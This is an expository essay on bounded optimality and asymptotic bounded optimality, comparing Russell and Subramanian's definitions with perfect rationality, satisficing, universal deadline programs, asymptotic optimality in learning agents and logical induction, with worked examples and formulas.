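# Asymptotic bounded optimality and convergence to perfect rationality as computing power grows

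## Perfect rationality, and the best program a given machine can run

Perfect rationality is the standard of classical decision theory. A perfectly rational agent takes, at every instant, the action with the highest expected utility given what it has observed so far. Utility is a number that scores outcomes, and expected utility is its probability-weighted average. Finding the best action takes computing time, so outside trivial cases no physical machine can be perfectly rational. Bounded optimality is a standard of rational behaviour for agents with limited computing power. An agent meets it when no other program its machine can run would have a higher average score over the situations the agent may face. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defined bounded optimality formally and proposed it as a foundation for artificial intelligence in place of perfect rationality.

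Machines do get faster, however, which raises the question of whether the best program for a fast enough machine acts as a perfectly rational agent would. Russell and Subramanian also defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, which allows a program to need a machine faster by a constant factor. The same question applies to that standard. The answer depends on which quantity each standard maximises and over which set of candidates.

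### Agents, environments and value

An agent here is anything that receives percepts and produces actions. At each time step, it receives one percept and produces one action. Its agent function $f$ specifies the action at time $t$ for every sequence of percepts, written $O^t$, that the agent might have received up to that time.

$$A(t) = f(O^t)$$

The agent function $f$ is like a table that lists what the agent does in every circumstance, but not how it chooses the action. Doing nothing counts as an action, so an agent still thinking at step 5 has a null action as its entry for that step. Because of these null actions, a slow agent and a fast one have different agent functions even if they would eventually settle on the same move.

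An environment $E$ consists of a set of states, a starting state, and two rules. The transition rule $f_e$ maps the current state and the agent's action to the next state, and the perceptual filter $f_p$ determines how much of the current state the agent sees.

$$X(t+1) = f_e(A(t), X(t)), \qquad O(t) = f_p(X(t))$$

Both rules are deterministic. Uncertainty comes in because the designer may not know which environment the agent will land in, and so works with a set $\mathbf{E}$ of environments, each with a probability $p(E)$. (The authors note that they could have allowed random and continuous environments at the price of messier notation, and that none of their results depends on the choice in a significant way.)

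Once someone has fixed an agent function and an environment, the entire history of states follows. A utility function $U$ assigns a real number to that history, and the number is the value of the agent function in that environment. Over a set of environments the value is the probability-weighted average:

$$V(f, \mathbf{E}) = \sum_{E \in \mathbf{E}} p(E)\, V(f, E)$$

The environments, their probabilities and the utility function together make up the task environment. The perfectly rational agent function is then the one with the highest value of all:

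$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

The maximum runs over every possible agent function. Nothing in the formula refers to a machine.

### What a perfectly rational agent does not know

A perfectly rational agent makes the best use of its percepts, but it can still be wrong. Suppose somebody has flipped a coin under a cup and the agent wins a point for naming the side that landed up. There are two environments, each with probability one half, and the agent's percepts are the same in both until it answers. An agent function gives the same output for the same input, so it names the same side in both environments, and its expected score is at most half a point. Even the perfectly rational agent therefore loses this bet half the time.

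Economists have sometimes meant something stronger by perfect rationality. The rational "economic man" described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* has perfect foresight of the consequences of each option. Perfect rationality in Russell and Subramanian's sense requires only the correct expectation. Their historical discussion takes this expectation over the agent's own beliefs, while their formal definitions use probabilities from the designer's description of the task. The two agree if the agent's beliefs match that description. Only the formal version matters from here on.

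If the coin is replaced with the millionth digit of π, the answer is the same in every environment, so some agent functions name it immediately, and $f_{\text{opt}}$ is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, observed that a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and was inclined to believe that the attempt would end in paradox, though he could not show it.

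The computing involved gets out of hand at sizes that look harmless. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered someone who wants to check 140 logically independent beliefs for consistency. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents*, there are about 1.4 × 10<sup>42</sup> cases to go through, which would keep a very fast computer busy for 20 billion years. (The encyclopedia describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form fewer than ten thousand pairs. The figure is 2<sup>140</sup>, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

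A perfectly rational agent can therefore be uncertain about the coin but not about the digit. Any difference between it and a real agent with the same percepts comes from limits on computing.

### Whose utility function it is

Russell and Subramanian place the utility function outside the agent, where it defines the problem the designer has to solve. Some agents may represent the utility function explicitly and consult it when they choose, but the definitions do not require this, or any planning or reasoning. For example, a strip of bent metal that switches a heater on and off has an agent function, and that function has a value under a utility that rewards rooms near 20 degrees, even though the strip contains no representation of that utility.

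The philosopher Thomas Icard takes the same view of a wide range of cases in *Resource Rationality* (2023). The utilities in such an analysis may come from an engineer who stipulates a task, a psychologist who scores an experiment, or reproductive fitness, and only in some of these cases would one call them the agent's own. A high value therefore describes the agent's behaviour in one task environment. One cannot infer from it that the agent has goals, or that its goals match the utility function used to score it, and the same agent function may do terribly under a different score or different probabilities.

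### Programs, machines and feasible behaviour

A machine $M$ comes with a finite set of programs that it can run, written $\mathcal{L}_M$. At each time step the machine takes the program $l$, the program's current internal state and the newest percept, and produces a new internal state and an action:

$$\langle I(t+1), A(t) \rangle = M(l, I(t), O(t))$$

The machine can carry out only finitely many instructions in one step. If the program has not reached a decision in that time, its action for the step is either null or a repeat of the previous action, depending on how it was written. Running program $l$ on machine $M$ against every possible percept sequence gives an agent function, Agent($l, M$). The action at a given moment may not be a response to the latest percept, since the program may still be working on a much earlier one.

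The agent functions that some program produces on $M$ are the feasible ones:

$$\text{Feasible}(M) = \{\, f \mid f = \text{Agent}(l, M) \text{ for some } l \in \mathcal{L}_M \,\}$$

Feasibility is a much stricter condition than computability. A function is computable if some program returns its output, however long that takes. It is feasible on a particular machine only if the output arrives at the right step.

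Russell and Subramanian illustrate the difference with chess. The environments are games under tournament rules against a population of human grandmasters, and the machine is a standard personal computer of the 1990s. The perfectly rational agent function maximises the expected total of points against these opponents, and they claim that no program can play this way. One can write a program that searches the tree of moves and replies to the very end and then makes the minimax move, which is the best move against a perfect opponent. But tournament games are timed, and a small flag drops on a mechanical chess clock when a player's time is up. The fall of the flag is a percept, which the program ignores. Its agent function gives "no move yet" at step after step, and continues to do so for an extremely long time after the flag has fallen and the game is lost.

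For this task the perfectly rational agent function lies outside Feasible($M$). Russell and Subramanian's response is to keep the utility function and the probabilities as they were and to change the set of candidates. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}),$$

where $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is simply the value of the agent function that $l$ produces on $M$. Some program always satisfies this definition, because the set of programs is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2<sup>26</sup> bits, which allows 2 to the power 2<sup>26</sup> different programs, a number with some 20 million digits. Far fewer of them play legal chess. One or more of those will have the best expected result under tournament conditions, and each such program is bounded-optimal. The authors add that they are not yet ready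 to announce which program it is.

The same count shows how few agent functions a machine can produce. Consider an agent that receives one bit and outputs one bit at each of 26 steps. It could see 2<sup>27</sup> − 2 different percept sequences over those steps, and an agent function may assign either action to each, so there are 2 to the power (2<sup>27</sup> − 2) agent functions. Far fewer programs fit in 8 megabytes, so almost every agent function for this tiny task is infeasible on that machine, even if one ignores speed. The best agent function may still be feasible, because a function that scores well can also be simple, and for many tasks it is.

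Because the feasible functions are a subset of all functions, the best program can never beat the perfectly rational agent function:

$$V(l_{\text{opt}}, M, \mathbf{E}) \le V(f_{\text{opt}}, \mathbf{E})$$

The difference between the two sides is the gap to perfect rationality. It is zero exactly when the machine can produce some agent function with the highest value. Both sides use the same percepts, probabilities and utility function, so the gap measures only the value lost on that task because of the machine's limits. The question of convergence is how this gap changes as the machine gets faster.

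### The right answer, too late

Russell and Subramanian call an agent like the exhaustive chess program calculatively rational, because it eventually returns what would have been the rational choice when it began to deliberate. Much of artificial intelligence up to the 1990s aimed at this property. Planners that reason logically towards a goal can have it, and so can programs that compute the best decision from a diagram of probabilities and utilities. Researchers typically built such a system and then sped it up by approximation, hoping to get close to perfect rationality. Russell and Subramanian doubt this method. Their chess program may take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long, and they suspect, though they admit they have no proof, that designs of this kind are poor starting points for finding the best program.

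Calculative and perfect rationality coincide when a problem is easy enough for the agent to find the answer before its environment changes. Some researchers had proposed restricting the theory to environments where this holds, which keeps the theory sound but excludes the hard problems.

A more natural repair is to treat thinking as one of the agent's choices. The statistician I. J. Good distinguished ordinary "type I" rationality from "type II" rationality, which he defined as maximising expected utility while taking into account the utility lost by deliberating. Type II rationality is also called metalevel rationality, because the agent needs a higher level of reasoning to decide which computations to carry out at the lower one. A metalevel-rational agent carries out the best available combination of deliberation and action for every decision.

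In chess with a time limit on each move, a lower-level computation is the expansion of one position, which means generating the moves possible from it. The type II agent carries out whichever sequence of expansions leads to the best move, out of all sequences that finish within the limit. There are so many short sequences that one nearly always happens to end with the right move ranked first, but finding that sequence is about as hard as finding the right move. The definition ignores the computation needed to choose the sequence, just as perfect rationality ignores the computation needed to choose an action. Good himself suggested a fairly simple and nearly practical procedure for controlling search in chess, which Russell and Subramanian judged far from optimal.

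They concede that other readings are possible. Good, and Herbert Simon in a similar remark, may have meant designing an agent that keeps deliberation costs low in general, which would bring them close to bounded optimality. But both wrote about finding the right deliberation for each decision. On that reading, type II rationality agrees with bounded optimality only if the designer is building an agent for one decision in one situation.

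### Why the best program need not take the best action

That last qualification points to the main departure from classical theory. A short LessWrong post by Christopher King (2025), *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, isolates it by comparing two agents. One follows the policy with the highest expected utility, where a policy is a rule for acting in every situation, much like an agent function. The other's policy is to choose, each time, the action with the highest expected utility. For agents without computational limits, the two are equivalent. The Bellman equation, the basic equation of sequential decision theory, sets the value of a state equal to the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. One can therefore build the optimal policy by choosing an optimal action in each state.

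When computation is limited, one cannot find the best program by first ranking the actions and then looking for a program that picks the top one, because the ranking depends on the program. King's first example is an agent whose computing produces heat. On an unbearably hot day, the best policy may be to compute less or to pass the work to a separate computer. Which action is best now depends on how much the agent has already computed, which depends on its program.

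This case does not quite fit the 1995 equations as they stand. In those equations the next state of the environment depends on the current state and the agent's action, and a program's internal work has no path to the outside except through the time it takes. One can repair this by counting the heat as part of the action. Two programs that choose the same moves while running hotter or cooler then have different agent functions. Icard offers another bookkeeping, in which the value of a program is its performance minus a cost for the resources it uses:

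$$V(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

One can also drop the cost term and exclude programs that exceed a fixed budget, which is closer to what Russell and Subramanian do.

King's other case needs no such repair. SHA-3 is a standard scrambling function that turns any input into a fixed-length string. It is quick to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hopeless to reverse. King generated 512 random bits, wrote them as a string of digits and letters, scrambled them, and then asked how many times the letter *e* occurs in the original, given only the scrambled version. For the string in the post the answer is 10. A program with realistic limits cannot work this out, and does about as well as it can by giving the average on every input. (King puts the average at 32, by dividing 512 by 16. But 512 bits make only 128 characters of this notation, each with a one-in-sixteen chance of being an *e*, so the right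 constant is 8.)

On King's string the best action is to answer 10, and a program that just prints 10 does so. If the task environment contained only this string, that program would be bounded-optimal. Over random strings it does worse than the program that always prints 8, and no machine can store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of the 2<sup>512</sup> possible inputs. The best program therefore gives a wrong answer on King's string. Knowing the right answer doesn't lead to a better program, because bounded optimality depends on performance over the whole set of environments, not on any single action.

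A commenter objected that SHA-3 can send several inputs to the same output, so a given string may have no original or more than one. King agreed and suggested a random one-to-one scrambling instead, which does not affect the point. The claim that no feasible program does noticeably better than the constant guess remains informal. King leaves the proof as an exercise, and it would have to assume that reversing the function is hard.

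### Satisficing, and the charge of regress

Herbert Simon, the economist and psychologist who introduced the term "bounded rationality", had been looking for a standard suited to limited agents since 1955. His best-known proposal is satisficing, in which an agent sets an aspiration level, a threshold of quality, and deliberates until it finds an option that reaches it. Someone who sells a house to the first buyer who offers more than a price fixed in advance is satisficing. Russell and Subramanian grant that this describes much actual behaviour, and that the best aspiration level can be calculated for certain problems. They object that only the threshold varies while the form of the agent stays fixed. In the search for a bounded-optimal program, a satisficing program is one candidate, and it is chosen if no other program does better on the machine.

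The phrase "bounded optimality" is older than 1995. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz, on a page headed *Bounded optimality*, traces it to his 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints*. Russell and Subramanian quote his 1987 wording, "the optimization of computational utility" given assumptions about the expected problems and the limits on reasoning resources. Horvitz also distinguishes the idea from Simon's heuristic approach, and he judges a system over a whole sequence of challenges. The 1995 definitions add a precise set to optimise over, the programs in $\mathcal{L}_M$.

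Simon himself was unconvinced that optimisation belonged here. Icard quotes him from 1991 denying that the study of bounded rationality is a study of optimisation at all, on the ground that the mind's solutions to hard problems are rather arbitrary. An older worry concerns regress. If good decisions require a good allocation of thinking time, then the agent must first decide how to allocate it, and that decision needs thinking time as well. Against type II rationality this seems to me-

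## What asymptotic bounded optimality says

A program is strictly bounded optimal only if no other program on the same machine scores higher by any margin, so a rival with one slightly quicker instruction can disqualify it. Russell and Subramanian thought that this notion might be too strong to allow many interesting general results, and they borrowed a remedy from the theory of algorithms. Computer scientists who compare sorting methods care whether the running time grows like $n \log n$ or like $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of items, but they don't count replacing "multiply by 2" with a quicker shift of the bits as an advance. Because they ignore such constant factors, their results don't depend on one particular computer, and they can analyse a large algorithm that calls smaller ones without tracking every instruction.

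### From running time to value

The usual notation for this is big-O. Let $T_a^*(n)$ be the longest time that algorithm $a$ takes on any input of size $n$. The algorithm has complexity $O(f(n))$ if there are constants $k$ and $n_0$ such that $T_a^*(n) \le k f(n)$ for every $n$ above $n_0$. The constant $k$ absorbs differences between computers, and the threshold $n_0$ removes small inputs from consideration. An algorithm is classically optimal if its worst-case running time stays within a constant factor of every rival's:

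$$\exists k, n_0\ \forall a', n:\quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow T_a^*(n) \le k\, T_{a'}^*(n)$$

Asymptotic bounded optimality (ABO) has the same form, with value in place of running time. It needs a number $n$ that measures the complexity of an environment, such as the number of cities on a travelling salesperson's route. Russell and Subramanian leave the choice of measure open. They write $V^*(l, M, n, \mathbf{E})$ for the lowest value that program $l$ obtains on machine $M$ in any environment of complexity $n$ from the set $\mathbf{E}$. The program $l$ is worst-case ABO on $M$ if

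$$\exists k, n_0\ \forall l', n:\quad n > n_0 \Rightarrow V^*(l, kM, n, \mathbf{E}) \ge V^*(l', M, n, \mathbf{E}).$$

In words, there is a speed-up $k$ and a threshold $n_0$ such that $l$, on a machine $k$ times faster, does at least as well in the worst case as any rival $l'$ on the original machine, at every complexity above $n_0$. Because $k$ and $n_0$ come first in the formula, the same pair must work for all rivals and all complexities above the threshold. The inequality is reversed from the classical one because higher values are better, while longer running times are worse. If $kM$ has $k$ times the speed, the property is "timewise", and if it has $k$ times the memory, the property is "spacewise". The authors describe a program with this property as "basically along the right lines".

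When the environments have probabilities, one can use the expected value instead of the worst case. A program is average-case ABO on $M$ if

$$\exists k\ \forall l':\quad V(l, kM, \mathbf{E}) \ge V(l', M, \mathbf{E}).$$

This condition involves no $n$ and no threshold. A strictly bounded-optimal program satisfies it with $k = 1$. Russell and Subramanian use the worst-case version from here on, and report that almost identical results hold for the average case.

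### Ordinary algorithms as a special case

ABO agrees with classical optimality where both apply. In what Russell and Subramanian call a classical task environment, the program receives a problem as its first percept. Its value is $u(T)$ if it returns a correct answer after time $T$, where $u$ is a positive function that decreases with time, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a program is classically optimal for a problem exactly when it is timewise worst-case ABO for the corresponding task environments.

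They present this as immediate from the definitions, and the steps are short. Take a program $l$ that always answers correctly. Its slowest run at size $n$ gives its lowest value, $u(T_l^*(n))$. On $kM$ every run takes $1/k$ of the time, so the lowest value becomes $u(T_l^*(n)/k)$. Because $u$ decreases,

$$u\!\left(\frac{T_l^*(n)}{k}\right) \ge u\!\left(T_{l'}^*(n)\right) \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T_l^*(n) \le k\, T_{l'}^*(n),$$

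and the right-hand side is the classical condition. A rival that errs on even one input of size $n$ has a worst-case value of 0 there, which any correct program beats because $u$ is positive.

A program that gives wrong answers on a few small inputs can still be ABO, since those inputs lie below $n_0$, but it isn't an algorithm for the problem in the classical sense. The equivalence therefore holds among programs that always answer correctly. A difficulty from the classical theory also carries over, because some problems have no fastest algorithm, even up to a constant factor. A later section discusses this.

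### Why the machine is faster and the clock is not longer

In ordinary complexity theory, giving an algorithm $k$ times as long to run is equivalent to giving it a machine $k$ times as fast. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote why they had to choose the faster machine. Their programs control their own running time and trade it off against the quality of the answer. Suppose an agent is thinking while a taxi waits with its meter running. We can't simply let its program run $k$ times longer, because the program determines when to stop, and every extra second adds to the fare. On a machine $k$ times faster, the same computation produces the same answer for $1/k$ of the fare.

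Slowing the whole environment, including the taxi meter, by a factor of $k$ would have the same effect, though the authors consider this less realistic. If the machine and the environment both speed up by the same factor, the advantage disappears, and a later section covers that case. The authors add that they would be happy with any program that met the standard for a nontrivial task on a nontrivial machine, "unless $k$ were enormous".

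### One program for every deadline

The constant factor makes it possible to construct a single program for a task whose time pressure is unknown. Designers often face this situation. For example, a mail-sorting machine has to read the address on each letter before the next one arrives, and the arrival rate may vary from day to day. Russell and Subramanian group value functions into a family if they rank actions in the same way at all times and differ only in how value depends on time. One family might cover every possible loss of value per second, and another every possible distribution of deadlines. A program is universally ABO if it is ABO for each member of the family.

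The agent in their example runs a program that is a sequence of rules. Each rule takes a fixed time to recommend an action of a fixed quality, meaning the expected reward if the agent took that action at once. When the deadline arrives, the agent takes the action recommended by the best rule it has finished. There are three rules: quality 0.2 in 2 seconds, quality 0.5 in 5 seconds, and quality 0.7 in 7 seconds.

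If the agent knows the deadline in advance, its best program is the highest-quality rule that finishes in time. No rule finishes within 1 second. The first rule is best for deadlines of 2 and 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8 seconds. The universal program runs these in order and would go on to the best programs for 16 seconds, 32 seconds and so on.

Now suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. Russell and Subramanian give the first rule followed by the second as a bounded-optimal sequence. The values below follow from their numbers.

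| Program and machine | Answer of quality 0.2 ready | Better answer ready | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule then second, on $M$ | 2 s | 7 s (quality 0.5) | 0.25 |
| Universal program, on $M$ | 2 s | 11 s (quality 0.7) | 0.16 |
| Universal program, on $4M$ | 0.5 s | 2.75 s (quality 0.7) | 0.55 |

On the original machine $M$, the universal program loses because it wastes time on short runs and its good answer arrives after the last possible deadline. On a machine four times faster it wins easily, and it would win for any distribution of deadlines, because at every moment its answer is at least as good as the best one that any sequence of these rules could have ready on $M$ by then. In this example a speed-up of 2.2 is enough. The hardest requirement is to match the quality of 0.5 that $M$ can reach after 5 seconds, and the universal program needs 11 seconds on $M$ to exceed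 that quality.

A machine four times faster is enough in every case. The argument comes from Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, and concerns algorithms that need to know their running time in advance. Suppose one runs such an algorithm for 1 second, then afresh for 2, then for 4, and so on. The run of length $2^j$ ends at time $2^{j+1} - 1$. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes, when all the time spent on it is wasted. Just before the run of length $2^{j+1}$ ends, almost $2^{j+2} - 1$ seconds have passed, and the longest finished run has length $2^j$. The elapsed time is therefore always less than four times the length of the longest finished run. On a machine four times faster, the universal program has by time $t$ finished a run at least as long as a run of length $t$ on the original machine, so its answer is as good as if the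 deadline had been known in advance.

Doubling is the right rate. If each run is $c$ times as long as the last, the same calculation gives a ratio that approaches $c^2/(c-1)$, which is 4.5 for $c = 1.5$, 4 for $c = 2$, and 4.5 again for $c = 3$. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, credit Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing with a 1999 proof that no schedule of any shape does better than four on a single processor. They themselves solved the problem for $m$ processors that work in parallel, where the smallest possible factor is

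$$\frac{(m+1)^{(m+1)/m}}{m}.$$

This is about 2.6 for two processors and 2.1 for three, and it falls towards 1 as $m$ grows. Adding processors reduces only the waiting time, since two processors that are each 2.6 times faster than the original do 5.2 times as much computing in total. The bound also assumes that nobody knows anything about the deadline or how answers improve with time, and that every run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues note that some algorithms can save information from one run to speed up the next.

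Each component of the universal program need only be ABO for its deadline, with its own constants $k_j$ and $n_j$, rather than strictly optimal. The universal program then needs a speed-up of four times the largest $k_j$ and environments more complex than the largest $n_j$. An infinite list of components may have no largest $k_j$, so the argument depends on the unstated assumption that the constants are bounded. They are bounded if every component is strictly optimal, because each $k_j$ is then 1.

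Russell and Subramanian also tried the construction on a simulated mail sorter, where neural networks read the addresses and those that take longer to run are more accurate. They varied the rate at which letters arrived and compared the universal program running on $4M$ with the best sequence of networks for each rate running on $M$. The universal program had higher throughput and accuracy over the whole range.

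### When to stop

An agent can easily tell when to stop if it perceives the deadline arriving. In the mail sorter, this percept is the arrival of the next letter, and the authors call it a herald. They prove that the universal program is universally ABO for uncertain deadlines if it stops when the herald arrives. They leave aside uncertain deadlines that arrive without warning.

With a running cost there is no signal to stop, so the universal program would keep starting longer runs while the taxi waited. Russell and Subramanian solve this with an aspiration level. For a given value function in the family, let $l_i$ be an ABO program for it that acts at time $t_i$. The aspiration level is the quality of $l_i$'s answer at that time. The universal program stops as soon as it finishes a run whose quality reaches this level. By the factor-of-four argument, this happens no later than $t_i$, so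 its answer is at least as good as $l_i$'s and comes at least as early. This makes it universally ABO whenever value depends on time in a known, non-random way.

Suppose each second before acting reduces the value by 0.05 and the three rules are as before. Their net values on $M$ are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35, so the best program runs the third rule and acts after 7 seconds. On $4M$ the universal program reaches the aspiration level of 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, for a net value of about 0.56.

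This is Simon's satisficing. The fixed form that Russell and Subramanian had objected to is good enough here, up to a constant factor, and one number adapts it to any penalty per second. But someone has to supply that number, which is the quality that a good program for that particular penalty would reach. In the general case it depends on the complexity of the environment too. The universal program also needs a way to measure the quality of its own finished answers. Both requirements are easy to meet with three rules in a table, but for a task like chess each could be as hard as the original problem.

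The example also shows a weakness in the standard. Suppose the penalty for delay rises to 0.12 per second, and the agent can act at once, without running any rule, for a value of 0. On $M$, the penalty for running any rule then exceeds the rule's value, so the best program acts at once and the aspiration level is 0. The universal program with that level also acts at once, on any machine. On $4M$, the third rule would take only 1.75 seconds and earn a net 0.49. The universal program forgoes this gain but still meets the standard, because the standard compares it with the best program on $M$.

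### A limit over environments

In the worst-case definition, the complexity of the environment, $n$, grows without bound, while the speed-up $k$ is a fixed constant. Both versions of the definition compare programs only with other programs, not with $f_{\text{opt}}$, the agent function of perfect rationality. Asymptotic bounded optimality therefore does not mean that the gap to perfect rationality closes as machines improve.

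An ABO program's gap may never shrink as its machine gets faster. If the deadline is 2 seconds, the program that runs the first rule and then acts is the best one on $M$, and hence ABO with $k = 1$. On a machine a thousand times faster it still runs the first rule and scores 0.2, although the third rule would finish almost immediately and score 0.7. It isn't even ABO on the faster machine, because no further speed-up lifts it above 0.2. Whether a program is ABO therefore depends on the machine it runs on.

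A stronger condition would help, namely that a single program is average-case ABO on $M$, $2M$, $4M$ and so on, with the same $k$ each time. Its value on each machine would then be at least that of the best program on a machine $k$ times slower. If the best programs approached perfect rationality as speed grew, this program would too, with a constant-factor delay. The universal program with heralded deadlines meets this condition, because the argument still holds when all the running times are scaled by the same factor. But the condition gives convergence only if the best programs converge, which needs its own proof.

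Russell and Subramanian speculate that ABO designs should remain stable over fairly wide changes in machine speed, provided that the machine is neither too small nor so powerful that it can feasibly compute the classically optimal decisions. The question of convergence to perfect rationality concerns the very powerful machines that this condition excludes.

### Meeting the worst-case version for nothing

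The threshold $n_0$ creates another problem when the environments have a maximum complexity $N$, because one can set $n_0 = N$. No environment is then more complex than $n_0$, so the inequality never has to hold and every program is worst-case ABO, including one that never acts. Russell and Subramanian avoid this by assuming classes of environments with unbounded complexity. That assumption suits the travelling salesperson problem, which has instances with any number of cities, but not a fixed environment, whose complexity stays the same while the machine improves. In a fixed environment, every program is still worst-case ABO, however badly it performs.

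Worst-case ABO can be trivial even when the complexity of environments is unbounded. If 0 is the lowest possible score and every program on $M$ has a worst-case value of 0 at all complexities above some threshold, then every program satisfies the inequality with $k = 1$, since it only has to score at least 0. For example, suppose $n$ coins are hidden under $n$ cups and an agent gets a point for naming every side correctly. For any answer, some arrangement of the coins makes it wrong, so every program has a worst-case value of 0 for every $n$, as does the perfectly rational agent function. A program that always answers "heads" and a program that stays silent are therefore both worst-case ABO.

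Deadlines have the same effect without any guessing. Suppose the agent has to sort a list within one minute and scores 0 unless the whole list is in order. In one minute $M$ can carry out only some finite number of instructions, say $B$. It cannot read a list much longer than $B$, so beyond that length every program scores 0 and every program qualifies. Classical task environments avoid this problem because they have no deadline, so $u(T)$ is positive however long a correct answer takes. They also assume a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that never runs out of memory. On a computer with fixed memory, long enough inputs don't fit, however fast it runs. A designer can get around these cases by allowing more time for larger problems or by giving partial credit. But nothing in the definition indicates that a task is one of them.

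### The price of the average-case version

The average-case version has no threshold, so every environment counts in proportion to its probability. A silent program fails the test whenever some rival scores more on average. With a single coin, silence fails because it earns nothing on any machine, while "heads" earns half a point on average. If there are infinitely many environments, their probabilities must still add up to 1, so the extremely complex ones carry little weight. This version involves no limit, and only the constant factor $k$ justifies the word "asymptotic".

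That constant can be arbitrarily large. For example, the one-bit agent of the previous section, with 20 steps instead of 26, has $2$ to the power $2^{21} - 2$ agent functions, a number with more than 600,000 digits. Before its first action, a program could work out the expected value of each function in the task environment, keep the best so far, and then follow the best one overall. Memory isn't the obstacle, since one table of answers takes only 256 kilobytes. On $M$, the program would still be searching when the task ended, having produced only null actions. On a machine faster by a factor with some 600,000 digits, it would finish in time and act exactly as a perfectly rational agent does. No program can do better than that, so this one is average-case ABO.

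The exhaustive chess program of the previous section might fail the test even on a machine $10^{50}$ times faster, because a program that sets traps for fallible grandmasters might score more points than minimax play.

The size of $k$ therefore matters a great deal, but the definition does not rule out an enormous $k$. Knowing that a program is ABO on average tells us very little unless we also know $k$. A result with $k = 4$, such as the one for the universal program when its components are optimal, is informative.

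### Limits over time

Other researchers use "asymptotic" for results in which the agent gains experience or thinking time. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) considers an agent that starts in an unknown environment and learns by acting. Its value at any time is an average of future rewards, weighted by a discount function. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a given class, the difference between the best possible value and its own value tends to 0 over time. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this difference over time tends to 0, which permits occasional serious mistakes forever.

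For the class of all deterministic computable environments, the results are mostly negative. No agent is strongly optimal if the discount function is computable. Suppose that in one environment "up" always gives a reward of ½ and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down". Now take a second environment that is the same, except that after that point a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 for every further "down". The agent never makes that run, so it never learns which environment it is in, and in the second it falls short of optimal by at least ¼ forever. Lattimore and Hutter construct a weakly optimal agent for some discount functions, including the common geometric one, but prove that no weakly optimal agent is computable. This is because for any computable agent there is a computable environment that runs a copy of it and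 gives a reward of 1 for doing something else.

An agent that lacks information falls short in Lattimore and Hutter's sense even if its computing takes no time or resources, so this shortfall has a different source from the gap to perfect rationality. They recount Laurent Orseau's proof that no Bayesian agent that maximises expected value under a fixed prior is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of computable environments, because such an agent eventually stops exploring. A perfectly rational agent in Russell and Subramanian's sense is an agent of this type, so when the set of environments is broad enough, it fails to be asymptotically optimal despite having no gap to perfect rationality. Conversely, an agent that falls short of perfect rationality by entering a trap it can never leave counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better from inside the trap.

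Convergence can be defined without reference to optimality. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a bounded agent as one with finitely many internal states, a rule for updating its state after each observation, and a policy that depends on the state alone. The definition limits memory but not the time that an update takes. The paper gives two definitions of convergence for such an agent. Its behaviour has converged when the smallest number of states that could produce its future behaviour can no longer decrease. Its performance has converged when performance changes only if the internal state changes. An agent that repeats one action for ever needs only one state, so its behaviour has converged from the first step. Every machine running that program would therefore count as converged in this sense, whatever its value.

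A theory of reasoning about mathematics comes closer to the subject. It covers how a reasoner should treat facts it has not yet computed, such as the millionth digit of π. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes reasoners that assign a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revise it day by day. The paper treats each probability as the market price of a share that is worth a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the day number) makes unlimited profits from these prices at limited risk.

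Garrabrant and colleagues prove that computable logical inductors exist and that each price converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging up and down, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The limiting prices obey the laws of probability, including the law that a sentence must be at least as probable as anything that implies it. The longer account, *Logical Induction* (2016), emphasizes that the prices also reflect patterns well before the reasoner could check the individual cases. For example, the probability that a remote digit of π is 7 should be about one in ten if nobody can predict that digit efficiently.

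This is a kind of convergence towards perfect rationality, since in the limit the beliefs become consistent, as classical theory demands from the start. But the limit is taken over days of thinking, and it applies to beliefs, not actions. *Logical Induction* acknowledges that its inductor uses resources inefficiently, does not make decisions, and has poor bounds on how fast it converges. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) objects that the theory sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs. Both are needed to compare the best program on a given machine with the ideal.

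Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, extend the approach to decisions. Their agent faces an endless sequence of choices, and for each one it picks an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, such as all three-layer neural networks or all computer programs of 8 megabytes, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. They call the agent rational if its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average in the limit, and if it has good reason to reject any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent expects. It has good reason if it has followed the hypothesis's advice again and again, and the rewards have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without bound.

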